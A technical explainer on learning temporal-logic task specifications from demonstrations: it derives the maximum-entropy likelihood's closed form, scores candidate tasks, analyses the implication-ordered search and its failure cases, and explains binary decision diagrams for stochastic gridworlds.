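A task specification φ assigns φ(ξ) = 1 to a trajectory ξ that meets the task and φ(ξ) = 0 to one that does not. This binary score omits a lot of detail that a reward function could express, but it reduces the maximum-entropy likelihood to a formula with two numbers per candidate task.

### The case for yes-or-no tasks

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that specifications can express memory, combine safely and survive changes in the environment better than rewards do.

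The drying rule, the earlier example of a task that needs memory, also depends on the order of events. Suppose one agent visits water, then a brown tile, then yellow. Another visits the same tiles but reaches the brown one before the water, which breaks the rule. The sum of tile rewards is the same for both agents, whatever reward each tile has. Discounting favours the first agent only if water has a higher reward than a brown tile, which the task doesn't require.

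*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves this point more generally. For each of three kinds of task, it finds cases that no reward based on the current state can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which such rewards can express tasks with several objectives, attitudes to risk, or requirements about what is possible. These results show the limits of rewards without memory, but they don't show that yes-or-no tasks are the only remedy, since a numerical reward that depends on history could also express the drying rule.

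Specifications can be combined with logical operators. The value of "A and B" on a trajectory is the smaller of φ_A and φ_B, and the value of "A or B" is the larger. The value of "if A, then B" is the larger of 1 − φ_A and φ_B. An agent can earn the reward for "A and B" only by satisfying both. If we add numerical rewards instead, a gain on one task can offset a failure on the other. For example, if recharging adds 10 and recharging while wet subtracts 2, an agent in a hurry will recharge while wet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that existing methods for combining soft-optimal policies don't rule out such violations either.

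The logical guarantee applies to trajectories but doesn't extend to probabilities. On a windy grid, an agent that has to recharge and avoid lava may touch lava more often than one that only has to avoid it, because its route to the recharge tile may pass near lava.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues support the argument about changing environments with an example. They removed the water and brown tiles from the gridworld and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward for "recharge and avoid lava". With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximises this reward avoids lava and recharges. When they also removed the top-left recharge tile and kept the same reward and discount factor, the agent walked through lava to reach another recharge tile.

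Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a yellow tile has a reward of 10 and lava has a reward of −2.

| Route | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Three safe steps to the nearest recharge tile | 10 × 0.69³ = 3.3 |
| Nine safe steps to the next one | 10 × 0.69⁹ = 0.35 |
| Four steps to the next one, with lava on the second | 10 × 0.69⁴ − 2 × 0.69² = 1.3 |

While the nearest tile exists, the agent goes there regardless of the lava penalty. Once that tile is gone, the agent stays out of the lava only if the penalty is above 4.0. Under the specification, every trajectory that touches lava fails, so the shortcut earns nothing however long the safe route is.

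The example depends on a moderate penalty. If no demonstration touches lava, keeping the penalty moderate requires a prior or early stopping. A huge penalty causes a different problem on a windy grid, where the agent may stay so far from lava that it never recharges.

The experimental support is also thin. A referee for NIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, complained that an earlier draft claimed learned rewards would cause unsafe behaviour but reported no experiments showing this. The draft did not show any agents acting on the learned specifications either.

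### Objectives that are matters of degree

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that specifications cannot directly express "run as fast as possible", which has no natural pass mark, but argue that a yes-or-no task can often produce the same behaviour. For example, if every step of a race carries a 1% risk of losing, "win the race" is enough to make the agent hurry, because it wins 82% of the time if it finishes in 20 steps but only 67% if it takes 40.

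*Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) collects more devices of this kind. If an episode can end at any step with probability 0.31, the agent prefers short routes exactly as it would with a discount factor of 0.69. If the model includes a chance of slipping, the agent keeps its distance from obstacles but will still use a narrow corridor when there is no other way. Enlarging the obstacles in the model would also keep the agent away from them, but could close the corridor.

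A plain specification treats one step in lava and ten steps in lava as the same failure, so nothing the agent does after the first step can change the result. Vazquez-Chanlatte makes observations noisy, so that a violation may go undetected. An agent with fewer violations is then more likely to satisfy the specification.

All of these devices express the preference through the dynamics instead of the objective. Someone still has to choose the 1% or the chance of slipping, and a wrong choice will distort the inferred task.

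Another NIPS referee wondered whether specifications could be combined with numerical rewards. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*. They infer an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the robot's progress by reading its observations one at a time. The automaton determines which sequences of observations complete the task, and probabilities on its transitions rank those sequences by how well they fit the demonstrator's preferences. The planner treats completing the task as a strict requirement and computes the whole range of best trade-offs between these preferences and quantities the robot should minimize, such as energy use.

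### Deriving the likelihood

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues start from the 2008 form of the maximum-entropy model and use φ(ξ) as its only feature:

$$P(\xi\mid\varphi)=\frac{w(\xi)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad w(\xi)=\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here λ is the rationality coefficient. Its value must make the agent meet the task with probability p, the *satisfaction rate*. Let W₁ be the total weight w of all trajectories that meet the task, and W₀ the total weight of the rest. Then

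$$Z=e^{\lambda}W_1+W_0,\qquad p=\frac{e^{\lambda}W_1}{Z},\qquad 1-p=\frac{W_0}{Z}.$$

The last two equations give e^λ/Z = p/W₁ and 1/Z = (1 − p)/W₀. Substituting these into the first formula eliminates both λ and Z:

$$P(\xi\mid\varphi)=\begin{cases}p\cdot w(\xi)/W_1 & \text{if } \xi \text{ meets the task},\\[2pt](1-p)\cdot w(\xi)/W_0 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The trajectories that meet the task have a total probability of p, and the others have a total of 1 − p. Within each group, a trajectory's probability is proportional to w.

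These are also the proportions of random behaviour. If all episodes have the same length and every state offers the same number of actions, uniformly random actions produce each trajectory with a probability proportional to w. Call this probability P_rand(ξ), and let q = W₁/(W₁ + W₀) be the *random satisfaction probability*, the chance that random actions meet the task. The likelihood becomes

$$P(\xi\mid\varphi)=P_{\text{rand}}(\xi)\times\begin{cases}p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ meets the task},\\[2pt](1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

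For example, suppose the agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and random actions succeed 10% of the time. Each successful trajectory is then 9 times as probable as under random actions, and each failed trajectory is one-ninth as probable.

The rationality coefficient follows from the same two numbers:

$$\lambda=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is 4.4 in this example. The values 1 and 0 for success and failure are also arbitrary. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show that almost any other pair would give the same predictions, because the model still has to match the same satisfaction rate.

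Unlike the reward methods, this likelihood doesn't need a planner to compute the agent's policy for every candidate.

### Scoring five demonstrations

If k of n independent demonstrations meet a task, their log-likelihood is

$$\ln P(X\mid\varphi)=C+k\ln\frac{p}{q}+(n-k)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

C is the log-probability of the demonstrations under random actions, so it is the same for every candidate. The satisfaction rate p is unknown, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replace it with the observed share k/n. Everything after C then equals n times a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins:

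$$\text{score}(\varphi)=n\,D(p\,\|\,q).$$

Suppose we have five demonstrations and three candidate tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations that meet it | Random satisfaction probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 10% | 11.5 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 2% | 13.2 |

Task C has the highest score even though one demonstration violates it. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.02), or 3.7, to C's score and 2.3 to A's, while C's single failure subtracts only 1.6. With a uniform prior over these three tasks, the posterior probability is 84% for C, 16% for A and almost zero for B.

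Vazquez-Chanlatte interprets the score as measuring how untypical the demonstrations would be of random behaviour. The quantity e^{−score} is roughly the probability that random actions would meet the task at least as often as the demonstrations do. For task A, e^{−score} is exactly 1 in 100,000. For task C, it is about 1 in 500,000, while the exact probability of at least four successes is 1 in 1.3 million.

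Baselines other than random actions are possible. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) first finds formulas that every demonstration satisfies, then uses demonstrations produced without the specification in mind to estimate the probability of satisfying each formula unintentionally. The choice of baseline can matter a lot. A random walk of 15 steps typically ends within about four tiles of its start, so it rarely reaches a distant corner. With random actions as the baseline, an agent that crosses the grid for any reason will therefore get a high score for "visit the far corner".

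### At least as good as chance

The divergence stays the same if we swap heads and tails on both coins, so every task has the same score as its opposite. For example, one of the five demonstrations meets "fail task C" and random actions meet it 98% of the time, so its score is also 13.2.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. Any candidate with p below q gets a posterior probability of zero. This rules out "fail task C", because acting at random would fail the task 98% of the time, and the demonstrator failed it only 20% of the time.

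The rule can also exclude the true task. In the earlier example where wind stops the agent from completing its task, the only demonstration is a failure, so the observed share is zero. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoided this problem in their test by fixing p at 0.9. But even with a fixed p, a failed demonstration always counts against a task if p is above q. The formula also doesn't depend on how the agent failed, so an attempt that the wind ruins at the last step counts the same as aimless wandering.

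The closed form also helps identify the base of the logarithms in that test. With p = 0.9, a failed demonstration is 0.1/(1 − q) times as probable as under random actions, a ratio of at least 0.1. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so the non-causal log-likelihoods of about −3 fit the formula only if they are base-2 logarithms. If so, random behaviour was about 9 times as likely as an attempt at the true task under the non-causal model, rather than the 24 times that natural logarithms would imply.

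### Guessing the satisfaction rate

Five demonstrations give little information about the satisfaction rate. An agent that meets a task only 55% of the time will still meet it in all five demonstrations about one time in 20. Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests estimating p from the observed share of successes when there are many demonstrations, and assuming a value when there are few.

In the example with three tasks, this choice can change which task scores highest. If we assume the same p for every candidate, C beats A when p is below about 98.5%. At 99%, A scores 11.5 and C scores 11.0, because such a reliable agent should hardly ever fail. Whether a task can still score highest despite a violation therefore depends on how competent we think the demonstrator is.

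### The narrowest task that fits

If two tasks fit the same demonstrations, the one that random actions satisfy less often always scores higher. Suppose we add a condition to task C that its four successful demonstrations happen to meet, and random actions now satisfy the task 1% of the time instead of 2%. Its score rises from 13.2 to 15.9.

Vazquez-Chanlatte connects this preference to the *size principle* from research on how people learn concepts. A given example is more probable under a small category than under a large one, because fewer members share the probability. The preference is often sensible, because if the agent only wanted to meet task B, all five demonstrations would be unlikely to meet a much stricter condition too. But an agent can also meet a strict condition out of habit. For example, an agent that always takes short routes will meet "recharge within six steps" even if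 its task has no deadline.

The extreme case is a candidate that contains exactly the recorded demonstrations. With four moves, 15 steps and no wind, there are 4¹⁵, or about a billion, possible trajectories. Five different demonstrations make up about 5 in a billion of them, so this candidate scores 96, well above tasks A, B and C. But it predicts that the agent will always repeat one of the five demonstrations.

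Apart from the rule about chance, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a uniform prior, so the only protection against this candidate is to leave it out of the pool. Their pool has 930 specifications from their own grammar of short formulas. It therefore acts as a prior that gives equal probability to everything the grammar can express and zero to everything else. A NIPS referee objected that the method's performance depends heavily on the hand-built pool. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later called good priors essential for avoiding overfitting.

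One such prior halves a candidate's probability for every bit needed to describe it. Listing five sequences of 15 moves takes 150 bits, at two bits per move, so the prior subtracts 150 × ln 2, or 104, from the list's score of 96. The list then ranks below the trivial task that every trajectory meets, which scores zero and takes almost no bits to describe. The same calculation limits how complicated a task five demonstrations can support. Task C's score of 13.2 offsets the penalty for only 19 bits, or about six symbols from an alphabet of eight. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis uses a similar prior, in which a task's probability falls exponentially with its size.

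*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses a simpler likelihood to favor narrow tasks. Each candidate task combines clauses about what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order. The likelihood depends on the number of clauses, so it does not require calculating how often random actions would satisfy the task. However, a clause that almost every trajectory satisfies counts as much as one that few satisfy.

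Like the 2008 model, the closed form treats random outcomes as more favorable to the agent than they are, so Vazquez-Chanlatte restricts it to settings where the agent's actions almost determine its trajectory. In random environments, the causal model also weakens the preference for narrow tasks. Narrowing a task by removing trajectories can make the demonstrated actions look like the only good ones, but it also makes them look riskier, because more of their possible outcomes count as failures.

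## How can an ordered pool be searched without scoring every candidate?

A candidate task's closed-form score depends on the share of demonstrations that meet the task and on its random satisfaction probability. Finding the share requires only reading through the demonstrations, and five demonstrations of 15 steps each contain just 75 steps in total. The random satisfaction probability, however, depends on every trajectory that random actions could produce, and there are about a billion of these even without wind.

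*Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) proposes a search that uses the logical relations between tasks. If one task implies another, the search can often discard the broader one without computing its random satisfaction probability. This paper was an early draft of the one that introduced the score, and the version published in 2018 simplified the method.

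### Why the random satisfaction probability is expensive

Without wind, the random satisfaction probability is the number of action sequences that meet the task divided by the number of all sequences. Computing it belongs to #P ("sharp P"), the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when any proposed solution is easy to check. In general it is *#P-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. No known method is fast in every case, but many practical tasks are easier than the worst case, and a compressed representation called a binary decision diagram often makes an exact count feasible.

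Simulation can estimate how often random actions meet a candidate task. In one early experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues simulated 240,000 random episodes for each of 25 candidates, which took about ten seconds per candidate. The estimates are least reliable for tasks that random actions seldom meet, which are the tasks the score favours. If random actions meet a task once in a million episodes on average, there is a 79% chance that 240,000 episodes contain no success. The estimate is then zero, and any demonstration that meets the task makes the task's score infinite.

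### Why the narrower task scores at least as high

Task A *implies* task B if every trajectory that meets A also meets B. For example, "reach yellow and avoid red" implies "reach yellow". Suppose A implies B, and k of the n demonstrations meet each task.

1. Every random trajectory that meets A also meets B, so A's random satisfaction probability is no higher than B's.
2. Every demonstration that meets A also meets B. Since the totals are equal, the same demonstrations meet both tasks, and both have the observed share p = k/n.
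3. The score is n·D(p ‖ q), where q is the random satisfaction probability, and its slope in q has the sign of

$$\frac{d}{dq}D(p\,\|\,q)=-\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is negative when q is below p, so the score falls as q rises and reaches zero at q = p. The assumption that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance rules out any candidate with q above p. Task A therefore scores at least as high as task B.

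Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues state the third step as Lemma 2, but the printed inequality is reversed and would make the score rise with q. The lemma's proof gives the correct direction, which the algorithm uses.

The draft did not yet assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, so its score rises again once q passes p. For example, if four of five demonstrations meet a task that random actions meet 95% of the time, the score is 0.7, even though the demonstrator did worse than chance. The best task among those with the same count could therefore be either the narrowest or the broadest, so the draft's algorithm checked both. With the assumption, the algorithm only has to check the narrowest.

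### Binary search on a chain

The simplest ordered pool is a *chain*, a list of tasks in which each implies the next. Suppose the candidates are "recharge within one step", "recharge within two steps" and so on up to 1,000 steps, and five demonstrations recharge at steps 40, 55, 60, 90 and 300. Four of the five meet every deadline from 90 to 299. The 90-step deadline is the narrowest of these 210 tasks, so the search can ignore the other 209. The same reasoning leaves one task for each possible count. With some invented random satisfaction probabilities, the scores are:

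| Deadline | Demonstrations that meet it | Random satisfaction probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 1 of 5 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 55 steps | 2 of 5 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 60 steps | 3 of 5 | 11% | 3.5 |
| 90 steps | 4 of 5 | 16% | 5.0 |
| 300 steps | 5 of 5 | 45% | 4.0 |

The 90-step deadline has the highest score even though one demonstration misses it.

In this example, we can read the five deadlines directly from the demonstrations. In other chains, a binary search can find the corresponding tasks. To find the narrowest task that at least four demonstrations meet, the algorithm tests the task in the middle of the chain. If at least four meet it, the algorithm keeps that task as a possible answer and searches the narrower half. Otherwise, it searches the broader half. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 tasks, so five searches need about 50. These tests take little compute, and they reduce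 the number of compute-heavy queries from 1,000 to five.

The running time is

$$O\big(|X|\,(T_{\text{data}}\ln|A|+T_{\text{rand}})\big).$$

|X| is the number of demonstrations, which is also the number of binary searches, and |A| is the number of tasks in the chain. T_data is the time it takes to count how many demonstrations meet one task, and T_rand is the time for one random satisfaction probability. Extending the chain from a thousand tasks to a million doubles the number of cheap tests but adds no expensive queries.

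### Breadth-first search on a partial order

Most pools are *partial orders* rather than chains, because they contain tasks such as "avoid red" and "reach yellow", neither of which implies the other. We can draw such a pool as a *Hasse diagram*, a graph with arrows from each task to the broader tasks it implies, leaving out any arrow that follows from the others. The impossible task, which no trajectory meets, is at the bottom, and the trivial task, which every trajectory meets, is at the top.

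The 2018 algorithm works up from the bottom:

1. Visit the tasks in breadth-first order, starting with the impossible task and moving outwards along the arrows.
2. At each task, count the demonstrations that meet it.
3. Compare this count with those of its direct predecessors, the tasks with an arrow into it. If any predecessor has the same count, skip the task.
4. Otherwise, compute the random satisfaction probability and the score, and keep the task if its score is the highest so far.

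Suppose five demonstrations all recharge and avoid lava, but two of them pass through water. The pool has six tasks above the impossible one, again with invented probabilities:

| Task | Direct predecessors | Demonstrations that meet it | Random satisfaction probability | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach yellow, avoid red and blue | Impossible task | 3 of 5 | 2% | 8.4 | Query |
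| 2. Reach yellow, avoid red | 1 | 5 of 5 | 10% | 11.5 | Query |
| 3. Reach yellow, avoid blue | 1 | 3 of 5 | 3% | 7.2 | Skip |
| 4. Avoid red | 2 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 4.6 | Skip |
| 5. Reach yellow | 2 and 3 | 5 of 5 | 20% | 8.0 | Skip |
| 6. Anything | 4 and 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 | Skip |

The search makes two computationally intensive queries and returns task 2. It never computes the probabilities or scores of the last four tasks, which the table includes only to show that none of them could have won. Task 5 can be skipped because one of its predecessors has the same count, even though another has a lower count. Both predecessors of task 6 were skipped, but task 6 can still be skipped because task 2 has the same count and implies them both.

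The graph can be missing some arrows. If it lacked the arrow from task 2 to task 5, the search would make one unnecessary query and still return task 2. A false arrow is worse because it could make the search skip the best task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore allow graphs built with quick tests that miss some implications, such as comparing the syntax of two formulas.

The running time is

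$$O\big(E+T_{\text{data}}\,V+T_{\text{rand}}\,|B|\,|X|\big),$$

where E is the number of arrows and V is the number of tasks. B is the largest *antichain*, a set of tasks in which none implies another according to the graph. The last term is a limit on the expensive queries. If the search has queried two tasks with the same count, neither can imply the other, because the rule would have skipped the broader one. There are therefore at most |B| queries for each count from 1 to |X|.

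This limit can be very loose. In the example, the largest antichain has two tasks, so the formula gives a limit of ten queries for a pool of six tasks. If no candidate implies another, the search has to query every task that at least one demonstration meets. More demonstrations can also slow the search, because tasks that each fit all of five demonstrations may fit different numbers out of a hundred.

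### A test with 930 candidates

The main experiment used the gridworld with lava and water. The robot started with the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava, but not the rule against recharging while wet. A person gave it five demonstrations.

Each candidate combined the known task with one added rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for describing the order of events. The rules came from a small grammar with the four tile colours, "not", "and", "if … then" and three operators about the past. "Historically" means always so far, and "once" means at least once so far. "Since" relates two events, so "not brown since blue" means that the agent has touched blue and has not touched brown afterwards, and is therefore wet. Removing the rules that nothing could satisfy left 930 candidates. One of the wrong candidates required the agent to be wet before entering lava.

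The search recovered the correct rule, "do not recharge while wet". The paper's formula puts "once blue" inside an "and", which the printed grammar does not allow, but the rule can be written within the grammar as "historically, if not brown since blue, then not yellow".

The search took about 95 seconds and scored 172 of the 930 candidates, or about 18%. Scoring a candidate took 0.4 seconds on average, so scoring accounts for about 69 of the 95 seconds. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report an improvement of about 5.5 times over scoring every candidate, which is close to the ratio of 930 to 172. The improvement in time was probably smaller. Scoring all 930 would take about 372 seconds, and if the other 26 seconds of work stayed the same, the search was about four times as fast.

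A NIPS referee doubted that the method submitted by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would scale, expecting realistic problems to need much larger pools and far more computation. The submitted version used two graphs with 127 tasks each, and the method was three times as fast as brute force. The final experiment used a larger pool and saved a larger share of the queries, but results from such small pools give little indication of how the saving would change with thousands or millions of candidates.

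### The cost of the graph

The search takes the graph of implications as given, so the 95 seconds do not include building it. The researchers translated each rule into a Boolean formula and used a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. The solver checks whether A implies B by looking for a trajectory that meets A but not B. This is usually easier than counting, because a single such trajectory shows that A does not imply B.

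But a pool of 930 tasks has about 864,000 ordered pairs to check, and skipping 758 queries saved about 300 seconds. If the solver tested every pair one after another, each test would have to take less than 0.35 milliseconds for a single search to save more time than building the graph took.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that this step can be slow, but note that many computers can share the work and that standard identities of temporal logic would have revealed most of the arrows. Whether one rule implies another does not depend on the wind or the layout of the grid, so the same graph can be reused for new demonstrations and environments, as long as the rules use the same colours. Building the graph is therefore easier to justify for a robot that will learn many tasks than for a single inference.

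The skipping rule makes the search faster, but the search also has to visit every candidate to count its demonstrations. This is trivial for 930 tasks, but the number of formulas grows extremely quickly with their length. By a rough count, the printed grammar produces about 37,000 formulas, many of them equivalent or impossible. Allowing one more level of "if … then" would raise this to about 700 million, and at one millisecond per formula, counting demonstrations alone would take eight days. Vazquez-Chanlatte later grouped the method with others that enumerate their candidates.

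### When the shortcut discards the best candidate

The proof compares likelihoods, so it identifies the MAP estimate only if the prior is uniform. Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy two tasks, and the narrower task implies the broader one. Random actions satisfy the narrower task 10% of the time and the broader one 20% of the time. The likelihood of the narrower task is then (0.2/0.1)⁵ = 32 times that of the broader one. If the broader task's prior probability is 100 times as high, its posterior probability is about 3 times as high. But the search returns the narrower task, because it skips the broader one when both have the same count.

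With seven demonstrations, the likelihood ratio would be 128 and the narrower task would have the higher posterior. With only a few demonstrations, though, conflicts between the prior and the likelihood are probably common. A narrower task is often a broader one with an extra clause, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it a lower probability. At three bits per symbol, an extra clause of three symbols lowers the prior by a factor of 512. The prior and the likelihood therefore often rank the two tasks in opposite orders in exactly those pairs that the skipping rule decides by likelihood alone.

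An example in the 2017 draft shows how serious this can be. Four of five demonstrations meet the true task, which scores 32.6. Suppose we add a candidate that accepts only those four recorded trajectories. It implies the true task and is met by the same number of demonstrations, so the search would skip the true task. The added candidate scores about 46 by the same formula. A prior that favours short descriptions would probably correct this, but not if the search never scores the true task.

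We can repair the rule by skipping a task only if a predecessor with the same count also has at least as high a prior. This guarantees the correct answer, but a prior that favours short descriptions would rarely allow a skip. A more flexible repair uses the narrower task's score, plus the broader task's advantage in log prior, as an upper limit on the broader task's score. In the example with the 100-to-1 prior, the narrower task scores 11.5, so the broader task can score at most 11.5 + ln 100, or 16.1. If another candidate has already reached 17 on the same scale, the search can skip the broader task. Otherwise it must query the broader task. The draft already used a similar limit, without priors, to avoid querying candidates that could not beat the best score so far.

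Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia warn that a prior can outweigh any structure in the likelihood that would make the search easier. One alternative is to give up the ordering and sample candidates from the posterior. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, 2018) does this with informative priors over temporal-logic formulas. The inferred formulas were over 90% similar to the true ones in both a synthetic test and a real table-setting task. Sampling can use any prior, but a limited number of samples may not include the most probable candidate.

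The shortcut can also fail with a uniform prior if we fix the satisfaction rate at 0.9, as in the earlier test with a single failed demonstration. Among the tasks that the demonstration fails, broader ones then have a higher likelihood, because the factor 0.1/(1 − q) rises with q. But these tasks all have a count of zero, the same as the impossible task, so the search would skip them all.

The proof also does not apply to the causal model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored eight candidate tasks on six demonstrations in a gridworld where the agent sometimes slipped. One demonstration failed because the agent could not dry off in time, but all six appear to have avoided lava. "Avoid lava" and the trivial task should therefore have the same count, and the closed-form score would be higher for "avoid lava". Under the causal model, however, the log-likelihood of "avoid lava" was 22 lower than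 that of the trivial task. The true task was the narrowest of the eight and had the highest likelihood, so the skipping rule would not have discarded it. But in a random environment, a broader task can be more likely than a narrower one that fits the same demonstrations, so the search cannot safely skip the broader one.

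## How is the likelihood computed when a task depends on history?

The causal model has no closed form like the one for nearly deterministic worlds, so each candidate task needs its own planner. The soft Bellman equations define a policy in terms of the values of states, but under the drying rule the current tile alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

### A tree of histories

The most general remedy is to treat every history as a separate state, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call *unrolling*. This produces a tree in which every branch splits into eight at each step, because the agent picks one of four moves and the wind either blows or doesn't. The tree has 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion, after 10 steps and about 35 trillion after 15.

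Each leaf is a complete trajectory. Its value is the rationality coefficient λ if the trajectory meets the task and 0 if it doesn't. The recursion then works back to the root, taking a log-sum-exp wherever the agent chooses and an average wherever the wind acts. (One passage in the paper swaps these two operations, but its equations are correct.)

Much of the tree is repeated. If the agent is wet, on a particular tile, with three steps left, its earlier route doesn't affect whether it can still complete the task. For the drying task, the only history that matters is whether the agent is dry, is wet, has finished or has failed. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a *binary decision diagram*, which finds the repetition automatically, so they don't have to add this memory to the state by hand for each candidate.

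### From a tree to a diagram

A binary decision diagram represents a yes-or-no function of a list of bits, so the method first translates each episode into bits. At each step, two bits encode which of four moves the agent chooses. Five more bits encode the wind, because its 1/32 chance equals the chance that five fair coins all land tails. A ten-step episode is then a list of 70 bits, and a task assigns "yes" or "no" to each list.

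Two rules shrink the tree into a diagram:

1. If two parts of the tree are identical, keep one copy and point both branches to it.
2. If both values of a bit lead to the same place, drop that bit.

Suppose an agent next to a yellow tile has two steps in which to reach it. At each step it either goes or waits, and wind blocks half of its attempts to go. Each step has one action bit and one coin, so the full tree has 16 leaves and 15 branching points. Once the agent has recharged, nothing else matters, so the diagram drops the remaining bits. If the agent waits, the first coin makes no difference. Waiting and being blocked also lead to the same situation, with one step left and no recharge. Only four branching points remain:

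| Branching point | Where it leads | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Second coin | Success or failure | λ/2 |
| Second action | Go: second coin. Wait: failure | V₂ = ln(e^{λ/2} + 1) |
| First coin | Success or second action | ½(λ + ln 2) + ½V₂ |
| First action | Go: first coin. Wait: second action | Log-sum-exp of the two values |

The ln 2 in the third row corrects for a skipped action bit. An agent that recharges on its first step still chooses between two actions of equal value on its second, so the recursion must add ln 2 for every action bit it skips. Skipped coins need no correction, because the average of two equal values is that value.

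Without the correction, the model would be biased against finishing early. At λ = 0 the agent should act at random, but on the first step it would go only 41% of the time. In practice the error may be small. Vazquez-Chanlatte reports that leaving out the correction made no qualitative difference to the learning and teaching experiments in the 2022 thesis.

Splitting a move into two bits doesn't change the results, because taking the log-sum-exp of four values is the same as taking it over each of two pairs and then over the two results. If the number of actions is not a power of two, some bit patterns don't correspond to any action. A third kind of leaf marks these patterns, and the recursion ignores them.

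The bits for earlier steps must come before those for later steps, and within each step the action bits must come before the coins. If the coins came first, the modelled agent would know about the wind before choosing its move. The 2008 form has the same flaw in RiskyPath. Engineers often reorder the bits of a decision diagram to make it smaller, but this requirement rules out most reorderings.

The program starts with small diagrams for the dynamics and the task, then combines them, simplifying the result as it goes, so it never has to build the full tree.

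### Fitting the rationality coefficient

The recursion gives a policy for any λ, but the policy also has to meet the task at the right rate. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia set this rate to the share of demonstrations that meet the task. Raising λ always raises the probability of success, so a *bisection* can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the thesis, the search for such an interval starts at λ = 1 and doubles λ until it is high enough.

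In the two-step example, suppose the target satisfaction rate is 70%:

| λ | Probability of going first | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 43.8% |
| 1 | 59% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 67% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 78% | 65.9% |
| 8 | 91% | 72.3% |

The answer lies between 4 and 8. The midpoint, 6, gives 70.2%, so the search continues between 4 and 6 and settles at about 5.9. Each try takes one pass through the diagram, and ten halvings reduce the interval's width from 4 to 0.004.

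No λ can produce a satisfaction rate of 80%, because even an agent that always goes will recharge only 75% of the time. If four out of five demonstrations happen to succeed, λ rises to the program's limit. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that λ = 100 is nearly optimal in practice, so little changes above that.

### Following a demonstration through the diagram

The diagram takes actions and coin flips as input, but a demonstration records actions and tiles, so the program has to find which coin flips could have produced each recorded move. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a SAT solver for this.

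In the original gridworld, if the agent tries to go left but ends up one tile down, all five coins must have landed tails. If it moves left, at least one coin must have landed heads. If it tries to go down and succeeds, the wind may or may not have blown, but this doesn't matter because both possibilities lead to the same tile and therefore to the same part of the diagram. Five coins have only 32 possible results, so checking every result at each step of six ten-step demonstrations takes 1,920 checks. The wind works the same way on every tile, so the program can also reuse most of the answers.

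The program then follows the demonstration through the diagram and adds up the log-probabilities of the agent's action bits. Each skipped action bit contributes −ln 2, because the agent is indifferent and picks each value with probability 1/2.

Suppose λ = 5.9 in the two-step example. If the agent goes, is blocked, goes again and recharges, its actions have a probability of 0.86 × 0.95, or 0.81. Random behaviour would produce them with probability 0.25, so this trip is evidence for the task. If the agent waits, then goes and recharges, its actions have a probability of 0.14 × 0.95, or 0.14. This second trip succeeds but is evidence against the task, because an agent that wanted to recharge would probably not have waited first.

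### How large the diagram can get

Let τ be the number of steps, q the number of coins per step, and |A|, |S| and |S_φ| the numbers of actions, states and memory values that the task requires. The number of nodes in the diagram is at most

$$\tau\,(\log_2|A|+q)\;\cdot\;2^q\,|A|\,|S|\,|S_\varphi|.$$

The first part is the number of bits in an episode. The second limits how many situations the diagram must distinguish at each bit. Doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 doubles this bound but multiplies the number of leaves in the tree by a billion.

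For ten steps on an 8×8 grid with five coins and four memory values, the bound is about 2.3 million nodes. In the experiment described below, the true task needed only 577.

But the computation avoids exponential growth mostly because the task needs little memory, not because of the diagram. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that one could also list every combination of time, tile, action and memory value, which takes 10 × 64 × 4 = 2,560 entries per memory value. Like the diagram, this table grows linearly with the number of steps, but with four memory values it would have 10,240 entries, about 18 times as many as the diagram has nodes. The diagram's advantages are its smaller size and that it can be built without first working out the minimal memory.

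Several things can still make the diagram large:

- **The task may need a lot of memory.** To check whether an agent has visited 20 landmarks in any order, the memory must record which ones it has visited, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets. In the worst case, a task needs the entire history and the exponential tree returns.
- **The probabilities may need many coins.** Fair coins can only approximate a slip probability of 0.1. Ten coins come close, with 102/1024, but raising q from five to ten multiplies the second part of the bound by 32.
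- **The world itself may have too many states.** The bound is linear in |S|, which is little help for the robot arm with 10¹⁴ states.

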